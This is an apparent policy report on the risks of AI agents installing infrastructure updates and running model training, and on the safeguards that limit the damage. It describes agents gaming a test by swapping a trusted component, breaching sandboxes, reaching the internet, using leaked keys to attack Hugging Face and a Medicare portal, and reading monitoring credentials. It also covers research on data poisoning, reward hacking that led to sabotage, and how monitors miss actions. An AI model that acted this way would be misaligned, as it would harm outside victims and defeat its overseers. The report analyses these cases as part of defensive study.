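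Read strictly, this rules out letting an agent install updates on a water company's controllers, at least without approval at each stage. But according to the guidance's opening, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities". If so, some organisations are already going further than the agencies advise, which they are free to do because neither document is binding.

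The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for AI in critical infrastructure have not yet taken effect. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, make it keep logs, design it so people can oversee it, and ensure it is accurate and secure. The organisation using it must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for another group of high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

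Even then, the duties may not cover an agent that installs updates. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as water pressure monitors, and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An operator could argue that this exclusion covers an agent that installs security updates, even though a mistake by the agent could stop every pump in the network. The argument would be weaker if the agent also installed ordinary updates or adjusted the controllers' settings.

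### The danger of updating too late

Restricting agents can also do harm if it leaves known flaws open for longer. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes flaws that the researchers' agent found in a manufacturer's heat pump systems. The agent showed that an attacker could change the heating settings remotely. More than 120 days after the researchers first notified the manufacturer, the flaws were still open, even those that a change of settings would have fixed. The researchers blame slow manufacturers and a shortage of people who understand both industrial equipment and security. They work for a company that develops security agents, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the delays they describe are plausible.

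Because agents help attackers exploit published flaws sooner, Koch wants company boards to track how long their organisations take to install patches. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, published in July 2026, advises boards to accept a greater risk of brief interruptions and bad patches on services connected to the internet. It recommends installing patches on those services automatically if a bad patch is unlikely enough or easy to reverse.

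The July guidance is compatible with the agency's advice on agents from two months earlier because it concerns services such as websites, where a bad patch usually means a short interruption. An update to a pump controller that is hard to reach and can't safely restart would often fail the test of easy reversal. Automatic patching also doesn't require an agent. Ordinary software can install an update at a fixed time and in fixed stages, without shortening the waits between them.

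An agent can speed up an update when the supplier has released it but the staff have no time to find out which devices need it, read the supplier's instructions and test it. At an understaffed company, that preparation could take weeks. An agent can't shorten the delay if the supplier hasn't produced a fix, or if the plant can stop only twice a year and the update has to wait for the next stoppage.

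The waits between stages account for very little of the delay. If a flaw has been open for 120 days, cutting the rollout from 16 hours to two shortens the exposure by about 0.5%, which doesn't justify the risk of disabling 40,000 controllers instead of 400. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the company might reasonably accept shorter waits, especially if it can't disconnect the vulnerable devices in the meantime. But that decision requires knowing how long the town can manage without its pumps, and a person should make it.

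The case for using agents is therefore strongest in preparing updates. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues provide some evidence that agents have the necessary skills. In a 48-hour industrial security contest with more than 1,000 teams, their agent solved 32 of 34 challenges and finished sixth, although they stopped it after 24 hours. People fetched the challenges for it and submitted its answers, and it used every available hint. The contest involved analysing malicious software and recorded network traffic, which is much more like preparing an update than installing one. A mistake during preparation leaves an error in a list or a test report, which staff can still correct before it disrupts any equipment.

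An understaffed company might use the agent to fill in for missing staff. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. After a bad update to its controllers, the company would need people who can drive to the pumping stations and run the pumps by hand.

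## What can go wrong when an AI system runs a long training job?

A mistake in a training job can produce a model that passes its tests, goes out to customers and helps to train the next model before anyone finds the fault. By contrast, when an update stops a water company's pumps, the staff soon know that something is wrong.

### From raw data to a released model

Suppose a company asks an agent to train a model that helps programmers. The agent first collects text and code, much of it from the public internet, and removes duplicates and junk. It then chooses settings such as the model's size, the mix of data and the learning rate. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in one text after another, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. For the next stage, reinforcement learning, the agent has to build environments, which are practice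 tasks and the software that scores the model's attempts.

The agent starts the run as one program on thousands of chips at once, so it needs access to the company's most expensive computers. It then watches measurements such as the loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve. If a chip fails or the loss suddenly jumps, the agent looks for the cause and restarts from a checkpoint. At the end, it evaluates the model on tests that were not part of the training. If the results are good enough, it copies the weights to the computers that serve customers.

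A person would normally approve the settings, read the test results and decide whether to release the model. They can miss a fault in the data or the scoring at all three steps, because the training loss may fall as usual and the tests may not measure what the fault affects.

### Hundreds of restarts

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually detailed record of a large run. Meta trained the biggest version of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips. The run stopped 466 times over 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update software or change the data. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the other 419.

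Frequent chip failures are normal in large training jobs. If each chip failed only once in five years, a group of 16,384 would still have a failure every 2 hours 40 minutes on average, and one failure can stop them all because they work in step.

Ordinary software handled nearly all of the stops, and Meta's staff had to do substantial manual work only three times, so most restarts don't require an agent. An agent is more useful for working out why a run keeps failing, but an agent with permission to repair a run can usually also change its settings, data or code. If one restart in 1,000 continued with a wrong setting, a run with 466 restarts would have a 37% chance of at least one such error.

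### What agents do in this work now

OpenAI's November 2026 figures show how uneven agents are at the different parts of the job. The table combines the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help, as given by OpenAI, iXBT and TechRadar:

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Analysis (a broad category) | 58% |
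| Building research infrastructure (a broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Agents are much better at monitoring a training run than at setting one up. If success at each step didn't depend on the others, an agent would build the environments, launch the run and monitor it without help only 8% of the time. People still have to step in often, which gives them a chance to see what the agent has done.

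The 79% covers all monitoring tasks together, so it doesn't measure how often agents catch a fault that raises no alarm. The 29% for environments is more worrying for security, because a broken practice task can affect what the model learns, while a broken chip stops the run. If a task has no proper solution, only an attempt that cheats can score, and training then makes cheating more likely.

### Why the harm can last

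A harmful effect of training is harder to remove than a malicious line in a program, which the owner can delete once they find it. Training spreads the effect of each document or score across billions of weights, and nobody can yet reliably find and remove the effect of just one. The harm can also spread, because the company copies the finished model, builds other versions from it and may use it to write or grade training material. The technical report from OpenAI mentions models that are never released to the public but are used to teach other models.

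An altered evaluation can hide a model's flaws. During the July 2026 tests, an agent replaced a trusted component of a security test in OpenAI's package store with its own version so that it could complete its task without solving it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine had run the replacement. If one had, the test could have credited a model with a skill it didn't have.

### Poisoned training data

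If the agent collects data from the public internet, an outsider with no access to the company can compromise a training job just by publishing documents that the agent is likely to collect.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden trigger in a model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by nonsense. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce nonsense after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack was unreliable with 100.

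Only 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect the largest model, although they made up just 0.00016% of its training data. That model had over 20 times as much data as the smallest, so if an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, affecting it would have taken over 5,000 documents. Someone checking by hand would be unlikely to find the 250. The data came to about 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. A person who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

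Producing nonsense is a harmless behaviour that researchers can easily measure. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to put back doors in code, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. A company's later training might also weaken the effect. But the result undermines the assumption that a larger dataset dilutes an attack.

A malicious employee could ask an agent that assembles a training dataset to add 250 malicious documents, without having to publish anything. The agent already has permission to add documents. The employee could also ask it to change the scoring so that the model earned rewards for careless code. Either change would look much like the agent's usual work.

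### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Companies often train one model on text that another has written, and they filter that text for harmful content. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a case in which filtering failed. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time afterwards.

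The researchers then used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The numbers contain information about the teacher's weights that only a closely related model can learn from.

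A company that builds several models from the same original is therefore the most exposed. A misaligned agent that writes training data for a related model could unintentionally pass on its faults, and a person reading the data would see nothing wrong. The experiments used simple traits and trained the student models on one narrow kind of data, so they don't show how strong the effect is in a normal mixture of training data.

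### When cheating earns a reward

A model can also learn bad behaviour directly from a faulty reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training that were known to allow such cheating.

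The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of cases. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in some agentic tasks.

When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This suggests that this misbehaviour came partly from the model learning to do something it recognised as forbidden. The researchers deliberately supplied the documents and chose tasks with known faults, so the 12% is not an estimate for a normal training run.

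OpenAI's 2026 investigation shows that part of this also happens without such preparation. It found that cheating, mostly looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code, rose over the training runs that produced the main model in the July breach. OpenAI notes that users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, so it is hard to decide which shortcuts to penalise.

OpenAI's investigation can't show that rewarded cheating caused the breach, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model that had the same training but no reward for cheating. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of cause, while OpenAI's investigation is better evidence that the problem arises in real training.

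### Messages left during OpenAI's training runs

In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. It kept trying and failed to get outside, but while trying it left a file in the company's package store. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a missing file about proteins and left a note in the store asking others to upload it.

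Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to reach the open internet. That day, agents in unrelated research found six leaked keys to Hugging Face accounts and used them to set up material on the site.

OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, after the agents' activity had put it out of service. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, an employee later said the team had cleared the messages without knowing about them. By then OpenAI had trained the main model behind the July breach while the message board existed. Agents based on that model soon set up a new board.

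Deleting the messages had not removed what the model might have learned from using them. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same throughout the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that rewards for this behaviour made the July message board more likely. The timing supports that view but doesn't prove it.

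### The September incident and the pause

On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A working shutdown could have stopped the model about 15 minutes after the breach.

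An unconfined model can be more dangerous during training than after it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not have completed their safety training. The company paused training of its most capable models and, during the pause, had teams of agents attack its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

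OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. It now trains its leading models without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can use without accessing live sites. This should prevent many repeats of the May and September incidents, although a missing page could make further tasks impossible.

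Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

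Pausing work on one model doesn't necessarily reduce training overall. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. According to OpenAI, increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop. The company would need to apply the same protections to those models, or some of the risk would shift to them along with the work.

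### Unauthorised computing and lost understanding

The incidents at OpenAI began with agents trying to complete assigned tasks. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) consider what agents with worse aims could do inside an AI company. A misaligned agent might put dangerous knowledge or goals into the training data it writes, falsify the results of safety experiments or fail to report bad behaviour when it grades another model. It might also use computing power meant for experiments to train its own model or to study how to evade its monitors.

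Small diversions of computing power could be hard to notice. Meta's Llama 3 run spent over 90% of its time on productive training, so losses of several per cent were normal. An agent that took 1% of that run's 16,384 chips for 54 days would have about 212,000 chip-hours for its own purposes. OpenAI's agents used their test machines for one another's projects in July, but the company's report describes no unauthorised training run.

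The paper also argues that developers must keep understanding how they train and test their models, even as agents take over the work. Otherwise a person may approve a release based on a safety test that an agent designed, ran and summarised. The approval would then depend on the honesty of that agent, or of a model closely related to the one under test.

This loss of understanding would be gradual, and there are already small signs of it. OpenAI says fewer researchers now attend the office hours where its teams help with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers may be getting good help faster from agents. But the teams also hear less about recurring faults, which are easier to recognise when the people affected talk to each other.

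Clymer and colleagues want companies to have protections in place before agents automate most internal research. By their definition, a company reaches that point when losing its agents would reduce productivity more than losing half of its engineers and researchers. OpenAI seems close to that point. iXBT reports that in a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep access to the best agents for three months. The comparison is rough, because the question was hypothetical and people may misjudge how useful their tools are.

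### How much of the work is exposed?

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic also estimates how much a company depends on agents for this work. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In conclusions quoted by Zvi, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

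According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the old pace was 1, it rose by 0.9 to 1.9, and AI contributed 0.72, or about 38% of the current pace. METR wouldn't be surprised if the current pace were really 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, it would contribute between 18% and 53% of the current pace.

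That measures how much AI speeds up the work, and the share of work exposed to an agent's mistakes is probably larger. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes more by assisting them than by working alone. A researcher may come up with an idea unaided but test it with data that an agent prepared and code that an agent wrote. A fault in either could affect the result, even if the agent saved only an hour.

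The estimates have serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimates. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence. The study supports the view that agents now affect a large part of one company's model development, but it doesn't show how often they introduce faults.

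### Will someone notice, and can the company go back?

Many training failures are obvious, and checkpoints make them easy to reverse. If a company saves a checkpoint every hour, a crash erases half an hour of training on average. Meta's run recovered from 466 interruptions this way. An agent that ruined a run by choosing a bad learning rate would waste money, but the mistake would soon show in the loss, and the company would not release the model.

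A hidden fault is much harder to reverse. Suppose poisoned data enters a 54-day run on day 10 and someone discovers it on day 50. Going back to day 10 would discard 40 days of work on 16,384 chips, or nearly 16 million chip-hours. The company can do this only if it knows when the fault began and kept a checkpoint from before then. If the data trained the model to respond to a trigger, tests that never include the trigger won't detect that behavior.

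People may also notice a problem and not act on it. Around 26 May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, weeks before the company rebuilt the store. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI itself judged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

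A company can restore an earlier checkpoint even after a serious failure, but it has to find every copy of the affected models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the main model involved in the breach and the models derived from it, and it isolated the saved checkpoints. It did not find the last known copy until nine days after it had linked its agents to the attack. Restoring a checkpoint also can't bring back data that has left the company.

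Returning to an earlier point in training and starting again from there is expensive, so companies have a reason to keep a faulty model and try to train the fault away. The extra training may improve only the behaviour it covers, as happened in Anthropic's reward-gaming experiment.

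## Which safeguards limit the harm, and how well have they worked?

Better training can't prevent every failure or theft, so owners also need safeguards that limit the damage. How much each one helps depends on the cause of the harm:

| Safeguard | Misaligned agent | Compromised agent | Malicious operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, expiring credentials | Limit what it can misuse | Limit what an outsider can reach or steal | Help if someone else issues them |
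| Network isolation | Keeps its actions inside | Also keeps stolen data from leaving | No help if the operator runs the network |
| Approval points | Stop a bad action if the approver understands it | Same | No help if the operator is the approver |
| Review of whole sessions | Can reveal where a series of steps is heading | Can also reveal planted text | Helps if the model's provider does it |
| Pausing and reversing | Shortens the harm | Same, but stolen data stays stolen | Helps if the provider can cut off access |
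| Records | Help to find the cause | Can show how the outsider got in | Can help to identify the operator |

A malicious operator can switch off any safeguard they control. The last column therefore depends on others, such as an employer who limits what staff can do or the AI company that rents out the model. If the operator runs an open-weight model on their own computers, only the victim's defences remain.

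### Credentials and network isolation

The main drawback of narrow credentials is that they slow work down. Someone has to work out what each job requires, and the agent has to stop when it needs a permission that nobody foresaw. Narrow credentials often fail because someone grants too much access by mistake. At Hugging Face, an old error in setting up the account meant that one stolen credential gave the agents administrator-level access to several clusters at once, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own report by the IT company noze.

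Restricting an agent's credentials also gives little protection if the agent can find other people's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with these credentials might be able to interfere with the system meant to detect it.

Network isolation failed at OpenAI because the agents' machines, which had no direct internet access, could still reach shared services that had it. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access was not enough. It now puts two separate layers of isolation around risky work, one at the agent's sandbox and one at the wider cluster of machines.

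Two layers of safeguards help most if they fail for different reasons. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a single mistake, such as a wrong setting they share, also disables both 1 time in 1,000, both fail about 1 time in 900.

Isolation can be expensive and delay research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after discovering the breach, OpenAI paused all research work in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access, then cleared each kind of job separately. A month later, a significant number of jobs involving GPT-6 Astra were still waiting. At an ordinary company, isolation is more likely to cause inconvenience, because an isolated agent can't read a supplier's manual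 or download a package unless someone provides a copy.

### Which actions are worth stopping for?

If a session has 2,000 actions and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the review takes almost 17 hours. For a task that takes four hours by hand, that is more than four times as long as doing the work, and 30 seconds is still too short to understand many of the actions.

An owner therefore has to choose. Stopping for approval is worthwhile if

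q × r × D > c,

where q is the chance that the action is harmful, r is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, D is the damage such an action would do, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a three-minute review costs $3, the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. The review then pays for itself if the damage would exceed $60,000. Running a test in a sandbox falls far below that, while deleting a live customer database could easily exceed it.

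An agent most needs to stop for review before actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data without a tested backup or publishing something. It should also stop before it changes a live system, gives anyone more access, or turns off logs or monitoring, because these actions can make later harm larger or harder to see. If a session contains 20 such actions, reviewing each for three minutes takes an hour.

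A person's approval fails as a safeguard when they agree without understanding the request, or when requests look fine individually but not together. A second model can take over some of the checking. OpenAI offers customers an "auto-review" mode, in which another model examines any action that needs elevated permissions and blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face breach, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

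OpenAI gives no false alarm rate with that result, and even a low rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a reviewing model checks all 2,000 actions in a session and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, raising about 20 false alarms. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a session contains 0.2 harmful actions on average, so about one alarm in 100 is real. A person who has dismissed 99 false alarms may well approve the next request without reading it.

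Approval points also slow down defenders, as a CyberScoop commentary notes. An owner can reduce the delay by deciding in advance which emergency steps need no approval. Disconnecting an ordinary office computer is a good candidate because staff can reconnect it later, but disconnecting a pump controller may not be.

### Reviewing whole sessions

OpenAI built a monitor that watches its long-running model over the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm.

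OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations from its own work in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and the company judged every miss low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

OpenAI's replay test is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI published no counts, and even if it had replayed 20 cases without a serious miss, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The model can also act differently in each replay, so some may have gone well by chance. And OpenAI designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the test is a poor guide to how they would handle unfamiliar failures.

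OpenAI also graded its own results, and one of the grades is questionable. When a machine stopped responding properly, the model issued a command to end every program it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it took effect, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity. If the command had taken effect, it could have destroyed hours of work.

Monitoring can only detect problems in the activity it covers. OpenAI published the replay results on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its monitoring had focused on staff use of its models and on major training runs, and did not cover every job in which models used tools. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

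OpenAI says this newer monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that, in almost every setting studied, monitoring a model's reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only its actions and final answers. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. An alert also does not guarantee that anyone will stop the work. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

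OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", or about 20 extra hours of computing for every 100 the agents use. Detectors that need little computing examine every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful models that need much more, so the amount of computing used for monitoring varies widely between jobs.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI has not said what share of its computing it monitors, so the effect on its total computing is unknown. If OpenAI monitored half of its computing, the 20% overhead would add 10% to the total.

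Even so, automated monitoring is cheap compared with human review. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, and monitoring would add $480 if its cost rises in proportion to use. Paying people $60 an hour to follow all 46 hours of a researcher's daily agent work would cost $2,760, and they would probably notice less.

### How long harm went unnoticed

The two best-documented breaches show very different delays. In the table, the number of days always counts from the start of the breach.

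| Breach | Began | Detected | OpenAI told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, detected by its own staff | 11 July | By 13 July (2 days) | |
| Hugging Face, detected by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) |
| Australian Medicare portal, detected by OpenAI | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) |

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these models connected the signals that revealed the attack. However, they made the connection late. According to noze, several systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody treated them as urgent enough or put them together. The agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours after they first obtained private files. Much of that time fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches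 someone within minutes on any day.

Safeguards against malicious users then hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. Commercial models refused to process a record of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Since a provider's safeguards can also block the victims of an attack, an organisation should prepare a model for this work before it needs one.

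OpenAI took a week longer to connect itself to the attack. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI learned of its own role on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found during an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

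The third row concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States, so accounts give both dates. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The government called the impact relatively minor.

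It is not certain exactly when OpenAI learned of the activity. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says only that the company spotted it in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that documents the government released in November show OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August.

Faster monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but not the next 29, when OpenAI already knew. OpenAI said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia, which runs Medicare, took only five days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw after the email arrived. Until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

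Part of the remaining delay was also avoidable. OpenAI emailed its warning to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent. A company that lets agents use the internet could agree with governments on emergency contacts beforehand, at very little cost.

### Pausing and undoing the work

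OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors find something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm and are expected to pause the work if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face breach, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, or about 320 an hour. A one-hour limit would probably have prevented most of the later spread, which took many hours, but it is too slow to reliably prevent harms that take only a moment, such as publishing a password.

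Pausing tests also requires a shutdown mechanism that works. In August, OpenAI was still building tools to stop tests across the whole company and to stop them automatically if nobody answered an alert. Its automatic shutdown failed in the September incident.

Alarms interrupt useful work even when they are false, and real ones can interrupt a lot of it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Damage is easier to reverse if the owner has prepared for it. Hugging Face could rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but it could not undo the agents' copying of private code.

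### Records and the rules on audits

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by reviewing records of billions of training and test runs. Services Australia could then search its own logs for anything OpenAI's email had left out. Records kept by both sides are therefore a useful check on a company's account of what its agents did.

Investigators can miss evidence even in records that nobody has altered. In Hugging Face's logs, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the rest were encoded. Full records also contain passwords, personal data and working attacks, so storing them safely costs money and sharing them with an auditor carries some risk.

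Outside auditors can assess only what they are given access to. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents' attack. The reviewers learned a lot about the agents, but the limit excluded much of the evidence on how well OpenAI's safeguards and staff had responded.

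Few binding rules require anything broader yet. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, and the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

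Whether companies notify anyone also depends largely on what they promise. An internal briefing for the Australian minister responsible said that the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications. The government has since set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the law is adequate, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

In September, an Australian official summarised news reports that OpenAI had committed to disclosing incidents within six business days if they were ready, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If OpenAI had applied the longer limit from 12 August, it would have disclosed the Medicare breach by 28 August, almost two weeks before it sent the email. But OpenAI would still have decided when an incident was ready and which investigations were minor.
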